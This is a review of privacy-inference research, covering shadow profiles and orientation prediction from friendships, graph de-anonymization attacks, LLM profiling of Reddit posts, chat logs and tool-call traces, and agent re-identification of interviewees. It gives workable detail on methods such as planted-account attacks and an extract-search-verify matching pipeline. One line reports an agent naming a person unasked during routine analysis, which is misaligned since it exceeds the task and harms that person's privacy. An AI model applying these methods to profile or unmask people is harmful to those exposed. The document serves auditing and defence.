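The method worked less well for lesbians and for bisexual men and women. It had only 21 examples of bisexual men to learn from, so its failure with them doesn't show that their friendships reveal nothing.

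Jernigan and Mistree also applied the program to 947 men who hadn't stated their orientation. They knew privately that ten of these men were gay, and the program flagged all ten. But a classifier that finds 83% of gay men would find ten out of ten about one time in six, so the result is no evidence that the program did better than that. It also doesn't show what share of the flagged men were gay. At the error rate above, the program would have wrongly flagged around 200 of the 947, and the students had no way to check those predictions.

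Other early tests found that friendships help predict people's attributes, though not always by much. Johnson describes a University of Texas study of 167,000 Facebook profiles, in which friendships alone predicted political affiliation better than guessing, and friendships combined with profile details predicted it best. Elena Zheleva and Lise Getoor at the University of Maryland hid half the profiles in each of four networks. They found that the groups people had joined revealed a significant amount, but friend links revealed less than they had expected.

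### Shadow profiles on Friendster

A shadow profile is a set of inferences about a non-user, or a user who disclosed nothing, drawn from what other people disclosed. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) tested how well Friendster, a social network that preceded Facebook, could have built shadow profiles. It presents no evidence that Friendster or any other company did so.

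The researchers used 3.4 million public Friendster profiles saved by the Internet Archive, with 11 million friendships between them, or about 6.5 friends per person. The paper's average of 3.23 counts each friendship for only one of the two friends. They took orientation from whether users said they wanted to date or have a relationship with men, women or both. Combining this with gender gave six groups, so a correct prediction had to get both gender and orientation right.

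The first test concerned users who disclose nothing. The researchers took about a million people who had stated an orientation and hid the profiles, but not the friendships, of a random share of them. They trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, on the ages, genders, relationships and orientations of people up to three steps away in the network. They repeated this with increasing shares of users disclosing, up to 90%.

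The second test concerned people without an account. Friendster numbered its users in the order they joined, so the researchers could treat the earliest users as members and those who joined later as non-users. They assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of members had shared their contact lists, and predicted each non-user's group from those contacts alone.

They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the true labels beyond what chance would produce:

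κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The researchers fitted a straight line to the rise in kappa as more people disclosed or joined, and called its slope the privacy leak factor. A factor of 0.24 means kappa rises by 0.024 for each additional 10% of users.

| Group | Share of users with a stated orientation | Leak factor as more users disclose | Leak factor as the network grows (90% share contacts) |
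|---|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual men | 47% | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Heterosexual women | 23% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Bisexual women | 16% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Bisexual men | 9% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Gay men | 4% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Lesbians | 2% | 0.02 | 0.004 |

Sarigol and colleagues emphasise that gay men lose more privacy than heterosexual men as other users disclose information, and the difference is large. As the network grows, however, gay men's leak factor is only about half that of heterosexual men, and the factor for lesbians is close to zero in both tests, so the finding doesn't extend to minorities in general.

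The leak factor also measures how fast predictions improve, not how good they are. For lesbians, recall was only 2% to 4%, so the predictions would have missed nearly all of them. But precision reached 60%, and at that level a woman flagged as a lesbian was more likely than not to be one.

For non-users, the average leak factor over all groups was 0.12 when half the members shared their contacts and 0.16 when 90% did. Contact sharing mainly raised recall, because the network can't predict anything about a person who appears in nobody's list. When 60% of people were in the network and 90% of members shared contacts, the classifier put 52% of the non-users who had at least one friend in the network into the right group. That is only modestly better than always guessing "heterosexual man", which would have been right for about 47% if the non-users had the same mix of groups as the users in the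 table.

The classifier's accuracy rose with the number of friends a non-user had inside the network, and with the number of friends those friends had. It identified only 9% of gay male non-users when about a tenth of their known friends were gay men, but did clearly better when the share was between 20% and 50%.

All of these "non-users" later joined Friendster and published a profile, so they may differ from people who stay off social networks. Hiding profiles at random has a similar weakness, since people who keep their orientation secret may have fewer openly gay friends.

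### Monophily: when friends of friends reveal more than friends

The simplest friend-based test guesses that a person has whichever attribute is most common among their friends. It fails when people with an attribute are no more likely than others to have friends with it, which is often nearly true of gender. Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, studied Facebook friendships at 97 American colleges in 2005 and found only slight homophily. At Amherst College, where men and women were almost equal in number, 55% of women's friendships were with women and 51% of men's were with men.

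Individuals differed widely from the averages. Some people had mostly female friends and others mostly male friends, regardless of their own gender. The researchers call this pattern monophily, or "love of one". At every college, the share of same-gender friends varied from person to person significantly more than chance would explain.

Suppose that half the men and half the women at a college each draw 80% of their friends from women, and that the other half of each gender draw 80% from men. On average, men and women both have equal numbers of male and female friends, so an observer can't predict a person's gender from the majority gender among their friends. But if Sam's friend Kim has 80% female friends, the observer can infer an 80% chance that Sam is a woman, whatever Kim's gender. If two of Sam's friends each have 80% female friends, the odds that Sam is a woman are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1,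 or 94%.

Altenburger and Ugander hid some users' gender, then predicted it by a vote among each user's friends and by a vote among friends of friends. Across the colleges, the vote among friends of friends did considerably better than the vote among friends, as did a logistic regression on a table like the one for Likes, but with a column for each possible friend. If people who are friends with Kim tend to be women, the regression gives Kim's column a weight towards "woman". In simulated networks with monophily but no homophily, the vote among friends had no predictive power, while the other two methods worked well.

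Because of the same variation, the 100 friends in the worked example provide less evidence than they seem to. The researchers measure this variation with a parameter, φ. For a person with d friends, the variance in the number of same-gender friends is 1 + (d − 1)φ times what it would be if the friends were independent. At Amherst, φ was 0.04, so the factor for 100 friends is 1 + 99 × 0.04, or about 5. One hundred friends there provide about as much evidence of gender as 20 independent ones.

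The study covered only gender, which it treated as having two values. Religion or sexual orientation could show more or less monophily, so an auditor should run both votes. A weak result from direct friends doesn't rule out a strong one from friends of friends.

### Combining friends with behaviour

Gong and Liu tested whether a person's friend list and record of behaviour together reveal more to an observer than either alone, using friendships from Google+ and reviews of apps, books and films from Google Play. They combined the data into one network, with a point for each person, each reviewed item and each attribute value, such as "computer science" or a city.

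To predict an attribute, their method gives the target person a stock of votes and spreads them through the network:

1. Everyone who holds votes passes them on in three equal parts: to friends, to people who reviewed the same items, and to people who state the same attribute values.
2. A tenth of all votes return to the target in every round, which keeps them concentrated on people who resemble the target. Without this step, the researchers proved, the method would give everybody the same answer.
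3. After 20 rounds, each person divides their votes among the attribute values they have stated, and the value with the most votes becomes the prediction.

The reported gains over other methods imply that the top prediction was right roughly 43% of the time, averaged over college majors, employers and cities. The best method using friends alone was right about 36% of the time, the best using behaviour alone about 21%, and guessing by popularity about 7%. Friendships therefore accounted for most of the accuracy on these attributes, and adding behaviour usefully improved it.

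When the researchers simply combined the friend and item columns in one logistic regression, it was right only about 27% of the time, less often than the best method based on friendships. An auditor who tries only this obvious combination could wrongly conclude that adding a friend list to a behavioural file creates no extra privacy risk.

These percentages describe users who reviewed more than most. For each of 210 attribute values, the researchers drew five people who had stated that value and had reviewed at least five items, while only a third of all users had reviewed anything. The researchers expected the method to work for sexual orientation and for political and religious views too, but they didn't test it on those attributes.

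### Why one person's silence is not enough

Leaving a profile field blank does not remove the evidence that friends provide. Hiding the friend list gives only limited protection. Gong and Liu note that an outsider can see a friendship if either person's list is public. Other members may see more than outsiders do. Marcus reports that Jernigan and Mistree got past the setting that hides friend lists because they belonged to the same MIT network as the people they studied.

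Someone without an account has no settings to change, whatever rights the law may offer. Sarigol and colleagues recount that in 2013 a bug revealed that Facebook was storing e-mail addresses and phone numbers collected from other users' contact lists. Facebook officials said this did not breach privacy because members had submitted the data voluntarily. But those members could consent only for themselves, and many of their contacts had never agreed to anything.

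An auditor can measure how well hiding a profile protects a person's sensitive attribute. The auditor takes people whose attribute is known and hides each test person's profile and friend list, but keeps every friendship that appears in someone else's list. If the attribute can still be predicted nearly as well as before, a privacy setting that covers only the user's own page gives little protection. The auditor can then hide more and more friends' profiles to find out how many people would have to hide theirs before the leak became small.

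### Finding people in an unnamed network

A company that wants to share its social network for research may replace each name with a random number and publish only the links. This may not hide people's identities, because an observer may know people in the network or be a member of it. *Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?* (Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg, 2007) contrasts this with receiving the complete social network of Mars, where the names would mean nothing to anyone on Earth.

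One attack begins before the network is released. The attacker opens a few new accounts, links them in a chain, and flips a coin for every other pair to decide whether to link them too. The attacker also links each target to a different combination of these accounts. After the network is released with names removed, the attacker searches it for the planted pattern. Each target is the only person linked to their combination of new accounts, so the attacker can identify the targets and see which are linked to each other.

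The attack works only if no other group in the network has the same pattern of links. The pattern must also have no symmetry, or the attacker couldn't tell the planted accounts apart. Random links nearly always satisfy both conditions once there are enough accounts, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. In experiments on a network of 4.4 million people, seven accounts were enough to identify 70 targets on average. Seven accounts can mark that many targets because they can be combined in 127 ways. The attacker then learns which of the 2,415 pairs among 70 targets are linked.

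Ordinary users can do something similar without planting anything. Backstrom and colleagues found that the vast majority of users could pool what they knew with a small group of friends, find their own group in the published network, and discover links among other people they knew. Nobody could detect this, because the group does nothing unusual before the release.

Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) argue in *De-anonymizing Social Networks* that neither attack works on a large scale. A group of friends can expose only people they already know. Planting thousands of fake accounts is very expensive or impossible in a network of phone calls, and real users rarely link back to fake ones. Narayanan and Shmatikov also searched a network of 5.3 million bloggers for seven-account groups that had the structure of one version of the planted attack and no links coming in. They found none, so planted accounts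 of that kind would stand out. Backstrom and colleagues had already said that this version was easier to detect than their main one. But even a small planted group is useful to an attacker who needs only a few people to start from.

### Spreading from a few known people to thousands

Narayanan and Shmatikov start with a network that includes names and one that doesn't, with some members in both. The observer first identifies a few of these shared members, called seeds. They might be the observer's own friends, users paid for information, or people exposed by a planted pattern. The researchers also give a method for finding seeds, which looks for four people who are all linked to each other and compares how many links each has and how many friends each pair has in common.

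The algorithm then spreads outwards from the seeds. Suppose the observer has matched Ana, Ben and Cara to numbers 12, 40 and 77, and that Dev is friends with all three in the named network. In the unnamed network, number 103 has links to 12, 40 and 77, but so does number 58, a celebrity. The algorithm counts the shared neighbours and divides by the square root of the candidate's number of links. If number 103 has 25 links and number 58 has 900, their scores are

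number 103: 3 ÷ √25 = 0.6

number 58: 3 ÷ √900 = 0.1

Number 103 is the better candidate. The algorithm accepts it only if it scores well above the runner-up and if a search in the opposite direction, starting from number 103, also picks Dev. The Netflix attack used the first of these safeguards too. Once matched, Dev counts as a known person in later comparisons. The algorithm also rechecks earlier matches as it makes new ones, because it makes most of its mistakes at the start.

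The process either dies out or spreads widely. The researchers tested it on pairs of networks of over 100,000 people each, made from one real network. The networks in each pair had a quarter of their people in common, and half of the links among those people. The process usually failed with fewer than about 15 seeds and succeeded with more than about 45. When it failed, it correctly identified a few dozen people at most. Above the threshold, extra seeds barely changed the share of people identified. The threshold depends on the networks and on the choice of seeds, so staying below these numbers doesn't guarantee anonymity. An observer with too few seeds can also keep collecting them until the process spreads.

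### The error rate on Twitter and Flickr

For the main experiment, the named network was Flickr, a photo-sharing site, with 3.3 million users. The unnamed one was a Twitter network of 224,000 users. The researchers knew about 27,000 true pairs from matching usernames and names, and used 150 of them as seeds. For the known pairs, the results were:

| Result | Share of known pairs, weighted by number of links |
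|---|---|
| Correct match | 30.8% |
| Wrong match | 12.1% |
| No match | 57% |

The algorithm gave an answer for only 42.9% of the weighted total, and 28% of those answers (12.1 ÷ 42.9) were wrong, so its precision was about 72% and its recall about 31%. The "only a 12% error rate" in the abstract is a share of the whole weighted total, including cases where the algorithm gave no answer. These figures give more weight to people with more links, so they aren't simple shares of users.

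The precision was also measured only on people known to be on both sites. Among users who gave their names, only 5% of the names on Flickr also appeared on Twitter, so most Flickr users had no true match. The experiment doesn't measure how often the algorithm matched these users to strangers, though the same researchers had tested for that mistake in the Netflix file.

Still, the result is impressive because the method used no names, locations or posts, and the links of people on both sites overlapped by less than 15%. Many of the wrong matches could also give an investigator a lead, since 41% led to someone directly linked to the right person and 55% to someone who reported the same location.

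*Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (2011) describes how a team later used the attack outside a privacy study, to win a contest on predicting missing links in an unnamed network. The network came from Flickr, so the team used seeds and propagation to match it to Flickr's users. The team could then look up whether two identified users were linked.

### What recent graph-matching research has changed

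Propagation's main weakness is that it needs a minimum number of seeds, and later methods reduced this weakness. *An Automated Social Graph De-anonymization Technique* (2014) trained a classifier to recognise matching people and tested it on parts of Flickr with about 50,000 users each. With fewer seeds, its success declined gradually instead of collapsing. *Quantification of De-anonymization Risks in Social Networks* (2017) lists other approaches, including one that first matches whole communities to find more seeds. It also describes researchers who matched location records to a social network by relying on friends' tendency to be in the same places. A file without a friend list can therefore still be open to this kind of attack.

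Mathematicians have since asked when an algorithm can match two networks without any seeds. They usually start with a random network, make two copies, delete some links at random from each, and scramble the names in one copy. The correlation between the copies is roughly the share of one copy's links that also appear in the other. Cheng Mao, Yihong Wu, Jiaming Xu and Sophie Yu proved that an algorithm can match nearly everyone in a reasonable time if the square of this correlation is above about 0.338, which means the copies share at least 58% of their links. The algorithm compares the tree-shaped patterns of links around each person. The limit is called Otter's threshold, after the mathematician Richard Otter, who studied the number of possible trees in 1948.

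The newest work makes such matching faster. *Achieving Almost Exact Recovery in Almost Quadratic Time* (2026) matches nearly everyone in time that grows slightly faster than the square of the number of people. *Near-Quadratic Error-Free Graph Matching above Otter's Threshold* (2026) aims for error-free matching at a similar speed. For a million people, the square is a trillion, a manageable number of steps for a large computer.

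These guarantees don't yet cover a case like Twitter and Flickr. If overlap means shared links divided by all links in either network, two equally large networks that share 58% of each other's links overlap by about 41%. The links in the Twitter and Flickr experiment overlapped by less than 15%. Real friendships also form clusters, which the simplest random networks lack. *Graph Matching in Random Geometric Graphs I* (2026) uses more realistic networks, in which people have positions in a space and link to others nearby. *Exact Matching in Correlated Networks with Node Attributes for Improved Community Recovery* (2025) adds information about each person to the links, which many real data releases would also include.

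A shortage of seeds is no longer a good reason for an auditor to call an unnamed network safe. The auditor can test the risk without unmasking anyone by making two copies of the network and deleting links at random from each. Deleting a third of the links from each copy leaves an overlap of 50%. The auditor should also remove some people from one copy, so that the test counts false matches, and then run the attack with many seeds, few seeds and none. The overlap with an outsider's network is unknown, so the auditor should test several levels, including one as low as the 15% at which Narayanan and Shmatikov still succeeded.

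## Testing text and assistant logs with language models

Posts, interviews and conversations with an AI assistant are free text rather than tables. To test them with the methods used on Likes, researchers had to choose features to count, such as words and phrases, and then find labelled writers for each attribute, who were scarce. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found only one commonly used source in English, a yearly competition whose data usually gave just age and gender.

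A large language model needs neither step. It has learned from vast amounts of text how places, jobs and ages show up in ordinary writing, so an observer can give it a stranger's posts and ask it to guess that person's location, job or age. An auditor still needs people whose attributes are known, but only to check the guesses.

### How weak clues narrow a location

An invented post reads, "Got the winter tires on before the first snow for once. Grabbed a double-double and took the ferry to work, but the fog on the harbour was so thick I couldn't see the other side."

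The post names no place, so software that deletes place names would leave it unchanged. "Double-double" is a Canadian term for coffee with two creams and two sugars. Suppose the observer considers only three Canadian cities, starts from their rough populations, and treats the other clues as independent. The relative frequencies in the table are invented.

| Clue added | How common it is (Toronto : Vancouver : Halifax) | Toronto | Vancouver | Halifax |
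|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65% | 30% | 5% |
| Ferry to work | 1 : 10 : 20 | 14% | 65% | 22% |
| Winter tires | 2 : 1 : 3 | 18% | 41% | 41% |
| Fog on the harbour | 1 : 1 : 4 | 8% | 18% | 74% |

Each row multiplies the previous probabilities by the relative frequencies and rescales them to total 100%. No clue alone would put Halifax above 22%, but the three together make it clearly the most likely city. A language model may not do this calculation, but it can combine the same associations without anyone listing ferries and fog as features. Sometimes one clue is enough. When a writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn", OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly guessed Melbourne, where drivers use this unusual manoeuvre.

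### What the 2023 Reddit study measured

Staab and colleagues randomly selected 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. They spent about 112 hours reading the profiles themselves so that no outside worker saw them. For each attribute they could work out, they recorded its value, how certain they were and how hard it was to infer. They could see which forum each comment came from and search the web in the hardest cases, while the models received only the comments.

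GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the 1,066 labels the researchers were at least "quite certain" about, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2%.

| Attribute | First guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

The researchers inferred the labels themselves, and no user confirmed them, so "correct" means that GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader. The test also leaves out anything such a reader couldn't find. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, but the researchers could assign only 1,184, and GPT-4's 85% accuracy applies only to those. They gave 311 of them the lowest difficulty score, which mostly went to attributes the writer had stated outright.

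The result on cost and speed is more important, because a patient investigator could already have profiled one Reddit user but not a whole forum. The researchers estimate that the model did the work at 1/100 of the cost of human readers and in 1/240 of the time.

Larger models in the same family usually do better. In this study, Meta's Llama 2 rose from 51% to 66% between its smallest and largest versions. Size is a poor guide across families, however. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) divides the work among several cooperating agents, which reached 85–92% accuracy according to Lermen and colleagues. These agents inferred more attributes when they had access to more of a user's activity.

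### What assistant logs reveal

People tell AI assistants about their work, health and families, so chat logs may hold more clues than forum posts. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) tested this on ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The donors also stated their age, gender and country, so the researchers could check inferences against true answers. The researchers removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, then gave the rest to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

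The model's weighted F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Weighted F1 averages the F1 score for each answer according to how common that answer is. About two-thirds of the users were men, so always answering "man" would score about 0.53 for gender. Country was probably the easiest to infer because most Brazilians write in Portuguese.

The errors followed stereotypes. The model tended to classify users who discussed technical topics as male and users who wrote fluent English as American. It classified half of the women as men and placed about half of the Pakistani users in other countries. It did not correctly identify the age of any of the 59 users aged 45 or over. People who fit these stereotypes are therefore much more exposed than the average accuracy suggests, while the model mislabels others.

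For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. Searches revealed more about religion and income, while ChatGPT conversations revealed more about age, education and voting preference. Auditors therefore can't assume that a result for one kind of history holds for another.

Many logs also state sensitive facts directly. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used a model to sort 179,057 conversations from the same donors, and the model found personal health data in 21% of the conversations. ChatGPT keeps a "memory" of facts about each user, and it saved over 95% of the entries without being asked to remember anything. An auditor should look for direct statements in both the conversations and the memory before testing what a model can infer from the rest.

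An assistant can also leak an attribute when it writes to someone on a user's behalf. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants the records of fictional users, including signs of one sensitive attribute, and had them answer routine requests about travel or meals. A second model then guessed the attribute from each reply. For example, an assistant might ask a hotel for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, which suggests diabetes.

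When told to protect privacy, three leading models named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. But the second model, guessing from their replies, had the attribute among its top three guesses in 16% to 25% of cases, after the researchers subtracted how often it made the same guess when the records contained no sign of the attribute. Each leading model wrote five replies per case, and the researchers counted a leak if any of the five gave the attribute away, so the rate for a single reply would be lower.

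### Naming the writer with web search

Language models can also re-identify the writer. The web-searching agents that Lermen and colleagues tested on Hacker News users did worse on Reddit, where success depended heavily on how distinctive the posts were. The agents named 13 of 25 academics, with five wrong names, but only 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice, with one wrong name. Many of the career-advice seekers wrote about software engineering in general terms and mentioned no employers or projects.

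Lermen and colleagues also tried the method on people who were actually anonymous. The AI company Anthropic had published 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. The researchers chose 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. The agent named 11 people. The researchers rejected two whose careers contradicted the interviews and judged the other nine correct. They published no names, and none of the scientists confirmed a match.

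*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) later examined all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking. The rate is probably lower because most of the interviewees were not scientists, and scientists' projects are often easy to find in published papers.

To measure success against known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews. They based each on a real person who had taken questions from the public on Reddit and linked to a web page about themselves. They removed names and other direct identifiers from the interviews and blocked search results from Reddit.

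Of the 15 combinations of model and settings tested, the best five correctly named 47% to 48% of the people. Three open-weight models named 15% to 28% without web search, using only what they had learned in training. Blocking search therefore doesn't remove the risk for people with a public profile.

The models' confidence ratings were also a fairly good guide to which guesses were correct. When Wen and Li kept only the guesses that a model had marked as highly confident, as an observer could also do, precision in six of the set-ups rose from 18–45% to 89–97%.

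*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Wen and Li, 2026) showed that an agent carrying out an ordinary analysis of the data can even name someone when nobody has asked it to.

### Searching a fixed pool of accounts

A test on the open web can't separate the model's contribution from the search engine's, or show how success depends on the number of candidates. Lermen and colleagues therefore ran a closed test, where the task was to match each of 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. As in the web test, these users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles themselves, and the researchers removed the direct identifiers before the test.

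The method has three main stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model summarises what each person has written into a short biography.
2. **Search.** A second model turns each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The accounts whose lists are closest to the target's form a shortlist.
3. **Verify.** A language model picks the best candidate from the shortlist or none at all. A stronger model checks the choice and gives a confidence score.

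With all 89,000 accounts in the pool and the confidence threshold set for 90% or 99% precision, the results were:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Netflix-style matching | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Extract, search and verify | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Verification matters most when the observer can tolerate few mistakes. The comparison with the Netflix method is less informative than it looks, because that method could use only 332 fixed attributes, such as cities and programming languages. The table shows how much identifying detail such a list misses, but it doesn't show that the Netflix method performs poorly on film ratings.

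Recall falls as the pool of candidates grows. At 90% precision, the full method found 68% of people among 1,000 candidates, 63% among 10,000 and 55% among 89,000. The paper's headline figure of up to 68% recall is therefore a best case. A straight line fitted to the results drops about nine percentage points for each tenfold increase in the pool. Extending the line gives 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, but these are rough guesses, since recall may not keep falling at the same rate.

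People who have written more are also easier to match. In another test, the researchers tried to match 9,781 Reddit users' posts in a general film forum with the same users' posts in specialised ones, using only their opinions of films. Recall at 90% precision was 8.5% overall, 3% for users who had discussed only one film in both places, and 48% for those who had discussed at least ten.

The figures so far assume that the person is somewhere in the pool. To test what happens when some people are not, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into two periods a year apart and added 5,000 users whose second period was missing. They calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the method could find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision.

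The test was too small to support that claim. Among a million people, 100 would have a match, and the method would correctly identify nine of them. To reach 90% precision, it could make only one false match in the entire million, and a test of 5,000 people can't measure an error rate that low.

The researchers expect the rate of false matches to stay the same for people who are trying to hide, even if recall is lower. Precision would then fall, because there would be fewer correct matches for the same number of false ones.

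They also consider whether the models had memorised Reddit and Hacker News in training. Results improved when the models spent more effort on reasoning, which suggests that memorisation did not fully explain them. Wen and Li's results without web search suggest that it can contribute.

### Matching texts by the same author

Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on what people said about themselves. Authorship matching can also use writing style, and it can link two texts to the same writer without finding the writer's name.

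*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested a type of service that forwards people's requests to an AI company without revealing who sent them. The company still sees the text and may have earlier conversations from the same customers under their names. The researchers took real conversations from two public collections, treated the newest quarter as anonymous, and compared the embeddings of those conversations with the embeddings of older ones.

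The threshold was set so that the method wrongly accepted 10% of users who had no older conversations on file. Among users who did have older conversations, it correctly matched at least one for 50% to 75% of programmers using coding agents, but for at most about 10% of people using a general chatbot. Random guessing succeeded for under 5% of the programmers and under 1% of the chatbot users.

The figure for programmers comes from only about 30 people. Programmers often return to the same project, so the subject of a conversation may help identify them as much as its style. For the chatbot users, a match is weak evidence by itself, because if half the users had older conversations, the method would produce about as many false matches as correct ones. The method also succeeded less often when the older conversations were less recent.

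In early trials, Pham and colleagues found that asking a language model to reorder the likely matches did not improve results. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, had more success with a knockout method, in which a language model repeatedly picks from a small group of texts the one most likely to share an author with the target. On anonymised reviews, the method found texts by the same author among tens of thousands with accuracy well above chance. Chance is close to zero in a pool that large, so the method could still miss most authors.

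### What tool-call traces reveal

When an AI agent books a trip or compares products, it calls outside services such as maps and shops. A tool-call trace is the record of these calls, including what the agent asked for and what each service returned. The services never see the conversation, but their records may still reveal something about the user.

In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) created 1,000 synthetic people whose characteristics roughly matched population statistics. An agent carried out four tasks for each person, one each in travel, health, shopping and career learning. The 4,000 runs produced 67,950 calls to real tools. A language model then guessed 17 facts about each person, including four identifiers: name, phone number, e-mail address and government number.

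| What the model saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No trace | 18.0% |
| Calls to one service | 24.2% |
| All calls in one task | 26.3% |
| All calls in all four tasks | 32.8% |

Given one task at a time, the model correctly guessed citizenship in 58% of cases and religion in 50%. But it got only 35 of 16,000 identifiers right (34 names and one phone number), which pulls down its average. Excluding identifiers, the model was right about 34% of the time, compared with at most 24% when there was no trace.

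The agent's requests revealed the most. A model that saw the requests but not the replies was right 27.7% of the time, slightly more often than with the full trace. Replies can mislead because they include hotels or products that the user didn't choose. A model that saw only the names and order of the tools was right 14.5% of the time, less often than when it guessed without a trace. A company that keeps traces should therefore worry most about the text of the requests and about linking one user's tasks.

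The attack is also cheap. The researchers' default model analysed all 4,000 runs for about $46, or just over one cent each.

### Whether synthetic people are easier or harder to profile

Synthetic people can bias a test in either direction. They can make inference look too easy if their designers include clues to the attributes being tested. In the tool-call study, a language model planned tasks using a person's full profile. Its instructions excluded identifiers and unrelated sensitive information, but it could still give a religious person a stereotypically religious errand. A second language model with similar stereotypes would then easily infer the religion. Real users often don't fit such stereotypes, as Zaman and Garimella found with women and older people.

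Wen and Li's interviews may also be too easy because each person's details came from public web pages, which the agents could find by searching for those details. Wen and Li also chose people who had publicised themselves. The best models named 48% of these people, while only 3.4% of the real interviews produced a verified match. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Wen and Li used a smaller model for at least part of the real test and had no confirmed identities to check the matches against. Still, the 48% is a poor estimate of the risk to an ordinary interviewee.

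Thirty people read a mix of real interviews and Wen and Li's synthetic ones, and judged whether each was real. They were right 49% of the time, about the same as chance. This shows that the synthetic interviews sound natural, but not that they contain a realistic amount of identifying detail.

Testing on synthetic people can also make identification look harder than it is. The names and phone numbers in the tool-call study were invented, so no outside record connected them to the person's behaviour. A real traveller may have a public profile that mentions the same employer, conference and home town as the trace. The near-zero recovery of identifiers therefore shows that the traces rarely contained or suggested them, but it is weak evidence about whether someone could match a real trace to a named person. Four tasks also give an observer far less information than months of real use.

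The bias can differ between attributes in the same data. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested 240 synthetic conversations, and the model's first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes it inferred. The synthetic conversations disclosed some attributes significantly more often than another set of conversations, called HOPE, and others significantly less often, so no single correction could turn the synthetic result into an estimate for real users.

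*SPARC* (2026) describes two ways to reduce the problem. One is SynthPAI, a collection of over 7,800 synthetic comments, whose paper reports that its conclusions also held on real data. The other is RedDust, which covers more than 300,000 real Reddit users, labeled from what they said about themselves, although people who state their age or job may write differently from those who don't. An auditor can use synthetic people to compare models cheaply, and then repeat the test with fewer, consenting users to estimate how much the real logs reveal.

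## Checking whether a prediction is valid

Researchers can calculate an AUC correctly and still give a false idea of what their model could do outside the test. Five checks catch the most common faults. An auditor can apply them, in this order, to a published claim or a new audit.

| Check | Fault it exposes | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the labels, and who is missing? | The test covers only clear or openly declared cases | The researchers dropped many people as "other" or "don't know", or took the two groups from different sources |
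| Did half the test cases have the attribute? | Precision looks far higher than it would be in the population | Precision falls when the auditor recalculates it with the real base rate |
| Did near-explicit items give the answer away? | The model is reading a disclosure | The AUC drops without those items, or without the most outspoken people |
| Does the model work on another platform, country or year? | The model learned local habits | The AUC drops on new data when nobody retrains the model |
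| Are the probabilities calibrated? | A predicted 70% doesn't mean 70% | Far more or fewer than 70% of the people given that figure have the attribute |

### The face-image study

The best-known case for trying these checks is a 2018 paper by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University. It reported that a computer model could judge sexual orientation from photographs of faces better than people could. According to KQED, they began with 130,741 public photographs from an American dating website and kept 35,326, which showed 14,776 people. Gay men, straight men, gay women and straight women each made up about a quarter. Wang and Kosinski labeled each user as gay or straight by the gender of the partner the user was seeking.

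A neural network called VGG-Face, built to recognise the same person in different photographs, turned each face into about 4,000 numbers. The researchers then compressed these numbers with SVD and fitted a logistic regression, as Kosinski had done with Facebook Likes.

| AUC | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Model, one photograph | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Model, five photographs | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Human judges, one photograph | 0.61 | 0.54 |

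Two American gay rights groups called the study "junk science". In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang answer their critics at length and say the results terrified them.

### Who supplied the labels, and who is missing

The labels are probably accurate, since people looking for a partner have little reason to lie about whom they want to meet. The weakness is the sample, which included only white Americans and left out bisexual people. It also left out anyone who kept their orientation off dating sites, the people a prediction could harm most. Kosinski and Wang reply that leaving out bisexual people doesn't change the finding that a model can distinguish gay people from straight people. That is true, but distinguishing those two groups is easier than classifying everyone.

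A later study shows how many people a label can leave out. Kosinski (2021), in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images*, used photographs of over a million people and reached an AUC of 0.72 for American dating-site users. Kosinski kept only the users who had chosen a conservative (27%) or liberal (23%) answer to the site's question about politics. He dropped centrists (17%), those who didn't know (26%), and a few smaller groups. The AUC therefore measures how well the model tells a declared liberal from a declared conservative, and doesn't cover the other half of the site's users.

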